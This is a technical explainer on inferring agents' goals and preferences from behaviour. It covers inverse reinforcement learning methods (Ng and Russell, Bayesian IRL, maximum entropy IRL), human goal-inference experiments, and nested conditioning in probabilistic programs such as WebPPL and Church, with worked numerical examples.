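# Inferring Goals and Preferences by Conditioning Probabilistic Programs on Observed Behaviour

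## What is inferred, and what a probabilistic program is

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that gets a high reward. Cognitive scientists call the inverse problem inverse planning, and study it as a model of how people infer each other's intentions. One approach in both fields is to write a program that simulates how the agent chooses, treat the agent's goals as unknown random variables, and keep or favour the runs that match the observed choices. This gives a probability for each goal the agent might have had. A program that supports this kind of inference is called a probabilistic program.

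Suppose a woman leaves work, walks past a donut shop and eats at a vegetarian cafe two blocks further on. Most onlookers would conclude that she prefers the cafe, because they assume that her actions tend to serve her preferences and that she knew what she was passing. If she believed the donut shop was closed, the same walk would be weak evidence about how much she likes donuts. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, based their experiments on a street map of this kind.

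Economists and psychologists want to make such inferences to explain what people do. Others want to help the person they observe. Evans and colleagues note that social networks already use a person's past behaviour to choose which stories and advertisements to display. Such inferences could also help designers of autonomous machines. A machine that plans needs a utility function to maximise, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016–2019) point out in the online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* that an appropriate one is often hard to write down. The ideal function would reflect what people want, so learning it from their choices would save the designer some of this work.

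### The decision problem and the agent

An observer first has to describe the problem the agent faces, usually as a Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the situations the agent can be in, which for the walker are locations on a street grid. Its actions are the moves open to her in each state, here up, down, left and right. A transition function T(s, a) gives the next state, or a probability for each possible next state, when she takes action a in state s. A utility function U(s, a), or reward function, gives a number for how much she values doing so. In an example from the agent-modelling textbook, Bob gets utility 3 from the vegetarian restaurant, 2 from a noodle shop, 1 from either branch of a donut chain, and −0.1 from every step on the way.

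An agent in an MDP knows which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent observes the state only in part and acts on a belief, a probability distribution p(s) over possible states. After each observation o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule, p(s | o) ∝ p(s) p(o | s). Bob faces a POMDP if he does not know whether the noodle shop is open.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state, including states the agent hopes never to reach. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* illustrates the difference with a hiker, Alice, who can take a short path to a peak along the top of a steep hill or a longer path away from it. On dry ground she takes the short path. If she has a 10 per cent chance of slipping sideways at each step, her best first move is towards the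 long path, but her policy still specifies what to do if she slips onto the short one. The observer sees a trajectory but needs something closer to the policy to predict what Alice would do in other circumstances.

How good an action is depends on what comes after it. The expected utility of action a in state s is therefore recursive:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent will take there, and E is the average over both. The recursion stops at a final state, such as a restaurant, or when time runs out. A valuable destination therefore raises the expected utility of every step towards it.

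An agent that always took the action with the highest expected utility would never make a mistake, and a single mistake in the record would then rule out the truth. Most of the work on this problem avoids that by assuming softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(α · EU(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(α · EU(s, b))

The denominator sums over all the actions b open to the agent, so the probabilities add up to one. The rationality parameter α sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At α = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as α grows the probability that it chooses the best action approaches one.

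The textbook illustrates the formula with Tom, who is choosing between an Italian and a French restaurant. He values a bad meal at −10, a good one at 6 and a spectacular one at 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the French one with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so their expected utilities are 3.2 and 5.3. Tom chooses the French restaurant about 89 per cent of the time when α = 1 and more than 99 per cent of the time when α = 3.

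A softmax agent's choice probabilities depend only on the differences in expected utility between actions, so it often chooses slightly worse actions but seldom much worse ones, such as walking off a cliff. This noise in the agent's choices is separate from randomness in the world, such as the chance of slipping on wet ground, which a sensible agent takes into account when it plans.

### From actions to preferences

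Let θ stand for everything the observer does not know about the agent: the utilities, perhaps α, perhaps the agent's beliefs. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | trajectory) ∝ P(θ) ∏ P(action | state, θ)

with one term in the product for each step of the trajectory. P(θ) is the prior, the probability the observer gave to θ before seeing anything. The product is the likelihood, the probability that an agent described by θ would have taken exactly these actions in these states. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of θ once the actions are in. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the observer computes the right-hand side for every θ and divides by the total.

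This formula omits the transition function T because its terms cancel in the division when the observer knows T. The full probability of a trajectory includes the probability of each move from one state to the next, but those probabilities are the same whatever the agent wants. For an agent in a POMDP, the observer must also infer what the agent believed at each step, because the probability of each action depends on that belief.

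Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses about the woman at the donut shop. Either the cafe has utility 3 for her and donuts 1, or the reverse. At the shop door she can go in, or walk two more steps and eat at the cafe, with each step reducing her utility by 0.1. If she prefers the cafe, walking on has expected utility 2.8 and going in has 1, so with α = 1 she walks on with probability 0.86. If she prefers donuts, the expected utilities are 0.8 and 3, and she walks on with probability 0.10. If the observer starts from equal priors and sees her walk on, the posterior probability that she prefers the cafe is 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.10), or about 0.90. If she walks past the shop again the next day, the likelihoods for the two days multiply and the posterior rises to about 0.99.

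The result depends heavily on both the prior and α. An observer who started with a 10 per cent probability that she prefers the cafe would reach about 49 per cent after one walk. If α = 0, the observer learns nothing from the walk, since a random walker passes the shop just as often whatever she likes. The same walk would make the observer nearly certain if α were 5. The observer can also infer α by including it in θ, but some assumption about how preferences lead to actions has to come from outside the data.

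### Programs that make random choices

With two hypotheses and one decision, the posterior can be computed by hand. Richer agents require a language for stating the model and a general method for computing the posterior, and probabilistic programming languages supply both. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent et al., 2018) defines such a language as an ordinary programming language with added constructs for drawing random values and for conditioning on observations. Almost every programming language can already produce random numbers, but ordinary languages lack a construct for conditioning.

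The examples here use WebPPL, a small language that Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2014), in the online book *The Design and Implementation of Probabilistic Programming Languages*, built on a subset of JavaScript. It has no loops, but functions can call themselves, so a program may toss a coin until it lands heads without fixing the number of tosses in advance. The following program adapts the three-coin example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*:

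```
var coins = function() {
  var first = flip(0.5);
  var second = flip(0.5);
  var third = flip(0.5);
  condition(first + second + third === 2);
  return first;
};
Infer({ method: 'enumerate', model: coins });
```

The program tosses three fair coins, requires that exactly two of them land heads, and returns the result of the first. Its output is the probability distribution of that result, given two heads in all. Three tosses give eight equally likely runs, and three of those contain exactly two heads: HHT, HTH and THH. The first coin is heads in two of the three, so the probability that it landed heads is 2/3, up from 1/2 before the condition.

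`flip(0.5)` is shorthand for `sample` applied to a coin-toss distribution, and `sample` is the general operation for drawing a random value. `Infer` takes a whole random computation and returns the distribution of its return values. In this program it lists every run, which gives an exact answer but soon becomes impractical because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of random choices. Thirty coin tosses produce more than a billion runs. `Infer` also offers approximate methods, and WebPPL picks a method based on the program's features if the user doesn't specify one.

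### Hard and soft conditioning

`condition` is a hard constraint that removes any run that fails its test. `factor` is a soft constraint that adds a number to the logarithm of a run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by the exponential of that number. The textbook's variant of the coin program replaces the condition with a `factor` whose score is the number of heads, so runs with more heads get more weight and no run is removed.

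| Heads | Runs | Weight with `condition` on two heads | Weight with `factor` on the number of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | HHH | 0 | e³ ≈ 20.1 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 1 each | e² ≈ 7.4 each |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 0 | e ≈ 2.7 each |
| 0 | TTT | 0 | 1 |

In the last column, the runs in which the first coin is heads have about 73 per cent of the total weight. Softmax choice uses the same exponential, so if a program draws an action uniformly and then calls `factor` with α times the action's expected utility, `Infer` returns exactly the softmax probabilities.

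The remaining operation, `observe`, conditions the program on a draw from a given distribution having a given value. *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs, 2021) explains it with two dice that sum to 8. One program could roll both dice and discard every run with a different total. Another could roll only the first die, x, and call `observe` on the second with the value 8 − x, which multiplies the run's weight by 1/6 if 8 − x is a possible roll and by zero otherwise. Both programs define the same distribution, in which x is equally likely to be any number from 2 to 6, but the second wastes far fewer runs.

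The same operation applies to evidence about people. The WebPPL tutorial *Bayesian inference in a probabilistic program* infers a propensity to help from 15 successes out of 20. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. `observe` weights each value by the probability it gives to that count, and the posterior average is about 0.73.

A continuous measurement, such as a distance or a waiting time, has probability zero of taking any one exact value, so a hard condition would reject practically every run. `observe` avoids this by using a probability density as the weight, and WebPPL's developers call `observe` essential for such data.

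*Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) describes the limits of soft conditioning. Suppose a program draws x from a standard normal distribution and the observer learns that x² = 4. By symmetry, x is 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each. A Bayes' rule that mixes probabilities and densities gives each value a "probability" of 2. Some systems give every run a weight of zero, and others force the user to add artificial noise to the observation, which changes the model. Saad nevertheless describes soft conditioning as the dominant approach and lists Gen, Pyro, Stan and PyMC among the languages that rely on it. The problem does not arise for walks on a grid, because each step is one of a few actions and a softmax agent gives every action a positive probability.

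To infer a preference, the programmer replaces the first coin with θ. The program draws θ from the prior, computes the agent's softmax probabilities in each state of the trajectory, and calls `observe` once for each recorded action. Each call multiplies the run's weight by P(action | state, θ), so the final weight is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. `Infer` then does the division that gives the posterior. For the woman at the donut shop, there are two runs, one for each hypothesis, with weights 0.86 and 0.10. Her choice can itself be the output of an `Infer` call, which places one inference inside another. The social cognition chapter of *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* recommends this for reasoning about someone who is reasoning.

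## Inferring rewards and goals before probabilistic programs, 2000–2010

In a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), Stuart Russell asked how an observer could determine the reward function that an agent is optimising. The observer would have a model of the environment and measurements of what the agent senses and how it behaves in various circumstances. Kalman had posed a narrower version of this problem, for deterministic linear systems with quadratic costs, and control theorists had already solved it.

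### Rewards that make a policy optimal

The simplest case is an observer who knows the agent's entire policy and knows that it is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised every reward function that fits such a policy. Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let γ be a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy. The value of following the policy from each state is then (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when

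(P_π(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every state s and action a

Here P_π(s) and P_a(s) are the next-state probabilities after the policy's action and after an alternative action a. The condition means that no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state.

Any reward that is equal in every state, such as zero everywhere, satisfies all of these constraints, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. To address it, they choose the reward that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, using linear programming to maximise the sum over states of the margin between the policy's action and the next best one. Parr's lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024) also list a cap on the size of each reward and a penalty on the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which favours solutions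 with few non-zero rewards.

These choices strongly affect what the observer infers about the woman who walks past the donut shop. If the cafe is worth x to her and donuts y, and we ignore the effort of walking, her walk implies only that x ≥ y. If the cap is 3, the largest margin comes from x = 3 and y = −3, so the observer concludes that she dislikes donuts as much as the scale allows. A penalty of λ(|x| + |y|) leaves that answer unchanged if λ is below 1 and changes it to x = y = 0 if λ is above 1. Her behaviour fits a mild preference for the cafe just as well as either conclusion. Later theorems established how much of this ambiguity any method can remove.

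Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to imitate an expert without determining which reward the expert has. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. The expert's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected feature totals, so any policy with the same totals earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Their algorithm repeatedly looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far, then computes the best policy for those weights. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* points out that the reward found this way need not be the expert's own. Such a reward is enough for copying a driver on familiar roads, but it is a weak basis for predicting what the driver would do if the roads changed.

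### A posterior over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) assigned a probability to every possible reward function. In one of their examples, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it either stays put or moves at random to one of two others. A high reward in any of the three states would explain this behaviour, so choosing a single reward function would misrepresent the evidence.

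Ramachandran and Amir use the softmax likelihood for each recorded action but replace the expected utility with Q*, the expected discounted reward of taking the action and acting optimally from then on. Their agent may make a mistake at the present step but plans as if it will make none later, whereas the expected utility in the recursion given earlier allows for future mistakes. They also assume that the agent is trying to earn reward instead of exploring, and that its policy does not change over time. The agent need not be infallible, and the observer needs to see only some of its actions.

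The prior replaces the margin and the penalty. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only a limit on the rewards. A Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero, suits problems in which most states are neutral, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends suits problems with a few valuable goal states. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their own. When the policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the reward that is most probable given the policy and a Laplacian prior.

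Computing the posterior requires a search over reward vectors with one dimension per state. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits hypotheses in proportion to their posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward vectors:

1. It starts from a random reward vector and computes the optimal policy for it.
2. It proposes a neighbouring vector, in which the rewards differ slightly.
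3. It checks whether the current policy is still optimal for the proposed rewards, and if not, computes a new one starting from the old.
4. It moves to the proposed vector with probability min(1, r), where r is the ratio of the new posterior density to the old, and otherwise stays where it is.

The third step takes the most computation because the likelihood depends on Q*, the solution of a planning problem that changes with every proposal. PolicyWalk reduces this work because a small change in the rewards often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the values of a fixed policy are a linear function of the rewards.

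The random walk provably converges in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states, if the prior is uniform and the limit on rewards shrinks as the number of states grows. Ramachandran and Amir consider this limit harmless because multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But with α fixed, smaller rewards make a softmax agent's choices noisier. Ramachandran and Amir's formula for the posterior also treats the softmax denominator as a constant, although it varies with R. A program that calls `observe` on a softmax distribution includes the denominator.

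They tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two deliberately imperfect simulated experts. One was a learner stopped before it reached the optimal policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. For both experts, Bayesian IRL recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. Neither expert was the softmax agent that the method assumes, so it tolerated at least these mismatches.

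### Probabilities for whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, returned to Abbeel and Ng's feature totals. Many different distributions over paths reproduce the same totals, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself least beyond what the data require. If actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

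P(path) ∝ exp(total reward of the path)

They fit the feature weights by maximum likelihood, raising a feature's weight when the observed paths contain more of it than the model predicts. This gives a single set of weights rather than a posterior distribution over them.

This formula spreads probability over complete paths, while Ramachandran and Amir's spreads it over the actions available at each step. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of 1/3. The stepwise model splits its probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets 1/2 and the other two get 1/4 each. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a defect, because routes with equal rewards should be equally probable. But the stepwise model would fairly describe a driver who decides at each junction without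 counting the roads beyond it.

They compared the two models on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described a route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. They trained the models on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The path model's predictions shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real routes, against 77.3 per cent for the stepwise model and 72.4 per cent for a baseline that picked the fastest route. Most of the gain over the baseline therefore came from learning the drivers' preferences, and a smaller part from the choice of likelihood. On a typical trip, the path model gave the recorded route nearly three times the probability that the stepwise model did.

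The model also infers a driver's destination. After the driver has gone from A to B, it compares, for each candidate destination, the total weight of all paths to it from B with the total weight of all paths to it from A. A destination becomes less probable if it is harder to reach from B than from A.

A road network is close to deterministic. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's weight by the probabilities of its transitions, an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the approximation implies a taste for risk. Take an agent who can reach a goal worth 5 by a safe detour that costs 2, or by a shortcut that succeeds half the time and otherwise costs 100:

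| Path | Reward | Weight in the path model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe detour | 3 | e³ ≈ 20.1 | 21% |
| Shortcut, success | 5 | ½e⁵ ≈ 74.2 | 79% |
| Shortcut, failure | −100 | ½e⁻¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0 | 0% |

The model predicts that the agent will usually take the shortcut and succeed, though no agent could succeed at it more than half the time. A softmax agent that compares expected utilities would almost never take the shortcut, because its expected utility is −47.5 and the detour's is 3. The error also affects inference, because changing the penalty from −100 to −10 barely changes the model's predictions. An observer who used this model and saw the agent take the detour would therefore learn almost nothing about how much the agent wants to avoid failure.

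Ziebart's later formulation, maximum causal entropy, removes the problem by returning to a choice at each step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The model now averages over next states before taking the exponential, so a lucky outcome can no longer outweigh a likely disaster. The logarithm in V raises the value of a state that offers several good continuations. On the three-route map, this gives the shared first stretch a probability of 2/3, which makes the three routes equally likely again. When every action has a certain outcome, the two maximum-entropy models are the same. Gleave and Toyer note that methods from this family later used neural networks to handle large problems, while researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

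### How people infer goals

These methods aimed to recover rewards or copy an expert. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2009), in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, asked whether the same calculation describes what people do when they watch someone move. Participants watched animations of a dot moving through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high, and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien. Three letters marked possible goals, and a wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in the way. The animation paused at chosen points, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

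Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models, all of which assume an agent who knows the maze, is penalised for distance travelled, and chooses moves by softmax. The first gives the agent a single fixed goal, the second lets the goal change with a small probability after any step, and the third allows one intermediate goal on the way to the final one. The fourth is a heuristic under which the agent is probably heading for whatever it has just moved towards. It is mathematically the same as the second model with a new goal drawn at every step.

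In the first experiment, 16 people judged the alien's goal as its path unfolded. In the second, another 16 saw a longer path and judged what goal the alien had at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's average cross-validated correlation with the human judgements.

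| Model | Goal during the path | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The high figures in the first column are weaker evidence for inverse planning than they look, because the heuristic does almost as well as the best model. Every model gave similar answers on most trials. The informative trials were those with a gap in the wall. When the alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants took the unused shortcut into account and rated the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, even when the alien's latest moves suited both equally. The heuristic ignores the earlier part of the path, so it rated the two goals about equally likely.

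The third experiment distinguished the models more clearly. People predicted a detour in a new situation when several earlier paths had passed through the same out-of-the-way square, and only the subgoal model reproduced this. No model performed best in all three experiments, so the results support planning as the basis of people's judgements more strongly than they support any one account of what a goal is. All the participants came from the MIT subject pool and were told that they were watching intelligent agents.

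### Goal recognition with a standard planner

A maze has few enough squares for an algorithm to compute the value of each one, but many other problems, such as delivering packages or stacking blocks, have too many states for this. A classical planner can still find an efficient sequence of actions from a known start to a given goal. Ramírez and Geffner used such planners to infer goals in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010). Their 2009 method had accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it matched the observations, so one wasted step could rule out the true goal.

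The new method compares two costs for each candidate goal G. One is the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions O in order, and the other is the cost of the cheapest plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(α · Δ))

A goal becomes more probable when the observed actions are an efficient way to reach it and avoiding them would be inefficient. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the planning problem for each observed action, which becomes true only if the agent has performed the observed actions up to that one in order. An unmodified planner then solves the problem twice for each goal, once requiring the last marker to be true at the end and once requiring it to be false.

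In one of their examples, an agent moves across an 11 by 11 grid with six possible goals. A straight move has length 1 and a diagonal move has length √2. After six steps, the shortest path to goal A has length 11.2 if it includes the observed moves and 8.1 if it does not, so the difference Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is only 0.8. Although the agent has not followed an optimal path to either goal, C is about seven and a half times as probable as A with equal priors and α = 1.

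The formula counts only the lowest-cost plan of each kind. If four plans for a goal tie for the lowest cost and only one of them fits the observations, the likelihood is 1/2, whereas summing over plans, as Ziebart does, would give 1/4. Ramírez and Geffner accept this as an approximation that works best when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones.

They tested it on simulated agents in six domains. In one, the agent stacks six lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. Given half of the agent's actions, an optimal planner always placed the true word among the most probable, but took about 24 minutes per problem. A fast planner that stopped at its first solution did so 54 per cent of the time and took 53 seconds. In a logistics domain, also given half of the actions, the fast planner was right every time and took about five seconds. The actions came from computer-generated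 plans, which were optimal in most domains, so the tests measure speed and consistency better than accuracy on human behaviour.

The calculation can be simpler still for navigation. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning*, proved that an observer who knows only where the agent started and where it is now will rank the goals in the same order as one who knows the whole route. The cost of the route already travelled is the same for every goal, so it cannot change their order.

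### One planner and one kind of error

Each of these methods assumes a particular way of planning. Ramachandran and Amir compute optimal values, Ziebart sums over paths, and Ramírez and Geffner run a classical planner. The methods explain any departure from the plan as random error, which is less likely the worse the error is. They treat departures with other causes as error too. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, the fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best with a rationality parameter of 0.5, compared with 2.0 for the model with changing goals.

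Baker and colleagues showed that an observer can infer goals better by using a different model of the agent, but they had to derive separate equations for each model. None of their models covers a mistaken belief. Suppose Bob walks towards the noodle shop, finds it closed, and goes on to the vegetarian restaurant. Under the model with one fixed goal, the first part of his walk is a series of errors. Under the model with changing goals, he changed his mind, and under the model with subgoals, he meant to pass the noodle shop all along. To conclude that he wanted noodles and was wrong about the opening hours, the observer needs a model in which Bob plans using his own beliefs.

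## Agents written as programs and conditioned on their actions, 2008–2014

An observer can represent Bob's mistake about the noodle shop with a program in which Bob plans from one map but walks through a town that matches another. To try a different account of Bob, the observer edits a few lines instead of deriving new equations. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2008) described a language suited to such programs. The language, named after the logician Alonzo Church, is a dialect of Lisp with random choices and a procedure for conditioning, `query`.

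### Conditioning as part of a model

`query` takes an expression and a test, and returns a random value of the expression given that the value passes the test. Goodman and colleagues define it in Church itself as a procedure that evaluates the expression, returns the value if it passes, and otherwise starts again. This procedure samples from exactly the right distribution but can take extremely long. Someone who chose each step at random from four directions would reproduce a particular 20-step path about once in a trillion attempts. Goodman and colleagues therefore added an MCMC algorithm that changes one random choice at a time, though they considered their implementation too slow for typical machine learning.

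Because `query` is an ordinary procedure, a program can call it inside another `query`. Goodman and colleagues suggested in their closing discussion that this could represent one agent reasoning about another. In *Reasoning about reasoning by nested conditioning*, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2014) used nested queries to model theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. Earlier formalisms let a modeller condition a model on data, but the model could not itself contain conditioning. In *Modeling cognition with probabilistic programs*, Stuhlmüller (2015) argues that models of reasoning about reasoning need this ability.

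WebPPL also lets one `Infer` appear inside another. According to the Church tutorial *Inference about inference*, Church programs could always nest rejection sampling, but needed special syntax to nest MCMC.

### Choosing an action by inference

An agent can itself use inference to choose an action, which is called planning as inference. The agent supposes that it has reached its goal and infers which action it took. In an example from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Tom wants pizza, and only the Italian restaurant serves it. The program draws a restaurant at random and conditions on Tom eating pizza. This leaves only the runs in which he went to the Italian restaurant, so he chooses that restaurant.

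Goodman and colleagues apply the idea to a game of several moves. The game ends at a random time, and the player wins if they are past position 5 when it does. Each "go" advances the player one position, but going on a red light sends them back to the start with probability 0.7. The program conditions on winning and returns the first move. Near the start, the player often runs the red light because they have little to lose. The probability of running it falls as the player approaches position 5 and drops sharply beyond it, where moving on brings no benefit. Goodman and colleagues point out that the player's behaviour stays fairly random throughout, even where one move is clearly better.

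### An observer around the agent

To infer a goal, the observer puts the agent's inference inside a second one. Suppose Sally is standing at a vending machine with two buttons. Button a gives a bagel 90 per cent of the time and a cookie otherwise, and button b gives a cookie 90 per cent of the time and a bagel otherwise. The observer sees her press b and wants to know what she was after. In WebPPL:

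```
var chooseAction = function(goal, machine) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var action = uniformDraw(['a', 'b']);
    condition(machine(action) === goal);
    return action;
  }});
};

Infer({ model() {
  var goal = uniformDraw(['bagel', 'cookie']);
  observe(chooseAction(goal, machine), 'b');
  return goal;
}});
```

The inner `Infer` models Sally's choice. Given a goal, it returns the probability that she presses each button. The outer `Infer` models the observer's inference. It draws a goal from the prior and weights it by the probability that Sally would press b given that goal. If she wants a cookie, she presses b with probability 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90. If she wants a bagel, she presses it with probability 0.10. With equal priors on the two goals, the posterior probability that she wants a cookie, given that she pressed b, is therefore 0.90.

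The result is less obvious if button b is broken and gives a bagel or a cookie with equal probability. If the agent presses b, the probability that it wanted a cookie is still about 0.70, because an agent that wanted a bagel would probably have pressed a.

| Machine | Presses b if she wants a cookie | Presses b if she wants a bagel | Probability that she wants a cookie, after pressing b |
|---|---|---|---|
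| Both buttons work | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| b gives each half the time | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Both give a cookie 90% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last row the observer learns nothing about Sally's goal, although she will very probably get a cookie. Her action is evidence about her goal only to the extent that another goal would have made her act differently. An observer who looked only at what b usually produces would get the last two rows wrong.

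The figures also depend on how Sally chooses. Conditioning on success makes her press each button with probability proportional to its chance of success. This is softmax choice with α = 1 if a button's expected utility is the logarithm of that chance. If Sally always pressed the better button, her choice would reveal her goal even with b broken, because b would be the better button only if she wanted a cookie.

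If Sally presses the working button b on three separate visits, the observer has to decide whether she had the same goal each time. A program that draws one goal for all three visits gives a probability of 0.999 that she wanted a cookie. Another program could draw an unknown preference, the probability that Sally wants a bagel on any given day, and then draw a new goal for each visit. If every preference is equally likely at the start, the three presses give a probability of about 0.78 that she will want a cookie next time.

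Church's `mem` operator can represent lasting traits because it makes a random function return the same result whenever it is given the same input. Two ordinary coin tosses agree half the time, but two calls to a memoised coin toss always agree. A memoised function from people to goals would give Sally one lasting goal and let someone else have a different one.

### What the agent knows

So far the observer and Sally have shared one description of the machine. The observer can also model Sally as reasoning about a different machine from the one that determines what comes out.

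Suppose Sally knows how the machine works and the observer does not. The observer treats each button's chance of producing a cookie as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and passes that machine to `chooseAction`. If Sally wants a cookie and presses b, the observer's average estimate of b's chance rises from 0.50 to 0.59 and the estimate for a falls to 0.41, even though the observer hasn't seen what the machine produced.

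Effort can make this evidence stronger. Suppose a machine has a single button that Sally can press one, two or three times, with prior probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. She presses it twice and gets a cookie. The observer can then infer that she wanted a cookie, that two presses tend to produce one, and that a single press probably does not, since she would otherwise have pressed only once. There is a smaller chance that she wanted something else, in which case a single press might well have produced a cookie.

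The observer may instead know how the machine works and wonder whether Sally does. She says she wants a cookie, presses button a and gets a bagel. She would press a with probability 0.10 if she knew how the machine worked, and with probability 0.50 if she thought the buttons were the same. With equal priors, the probability that she knew is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50), or about 0.17.

That inference depends on her announcement. If the observer had to infer her goal as well, with equal priors, pressing a would leave the probability that she knows the machine at exactly 0.5, because a knowledgeable person who wanted a bagel would press a, and so might an ignorant person who wanted a cookie. The observer would still infer a 0.70 probability that she wanted a bagel.

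To infer a specific false belief, the observer samples a separate imaginary machine for Sally. Her choice depends on the imaginary machine, while the real one determines what she gets. After she asks for a cookie and presses button a, the observer's average estimate is that she believed the button had a 59 per cent chance of producing a cookie, though its real chance is 10 per cent. Similarly, Bob plans his walk using a map on which the noodle shop is open, but the real map determines what he finds when he arrives.

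### Where to put the utilities

Sally's outcomes either satisfy her or do not, but Tom's meals are better or worse by degrees. He still values a bad meal at −10, a good one at 6 and a spectacular one at 8, and the French restaurant is still the safer choice. The programmer can replace `condition` with `factor`, but there are two plausible places to put it:

```
var weightByExpectedUtility = function() {
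  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  factor(expectedUtility(action));
  return action;
};

var weightByOutcome = function() {
  var action = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
  var meal = serve(action);
  factor(utility(meal));
  return action;
};
```

`weightByExpectedUtility` averages utility over the meals before applying the weight. This is softmax choice with α = 1, so Tom chooses the French restaurant with probability 0.89, as before.

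`weightByOutcome` simulates a single meal and weights the run by how good that meal is. When `Infer` adds up the runs, each restaurant's weight is an average of exponentials, in which each meal counts according to its probability:

Italian: 0.2e⁻¹⁰ + 0.6e⁶ + 0.2e⁸ ≈ 838

French: 0.05e⁻¹⁰ + 0.9e⁶ + 0.05e⁸ ≈ 512

Tom now chooses the French restaurant with probability only 0.38. A spectacular meal has a weight of almost 3,000 and a bad one almost zero, so the Italian restaurant's better chance of a spectacular meal outweighs its risk of a bad one. Even if a bad meal were worth −1,000 to him, Tom would still prefer the Italian restaurant, where one meal in five is bad. Ziebart's path model has the same flaw with risky shortcuts, because in both models the agent plans as if it could choose the outcomes of chance events.

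The misplaced line also distorts inference about Tom's preferences. Suppose the observer thinks Tom is equally likely to value a bad meal at −10 or at 6, the same as a good one. Tom goes to the French restaurant. With `weightByExpectedUtility`, the probability that he dislikes bad meals rises to 0.68. With `weightByOutcome`, it rises only to 0.51, because Tom is modelled as ignoring bad luck and so behaves almost the same under both hypotheses. The two programs agree when each action has a certain outcome, so tests in a deterministic world would not reveal the error.

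### Plans of many steps

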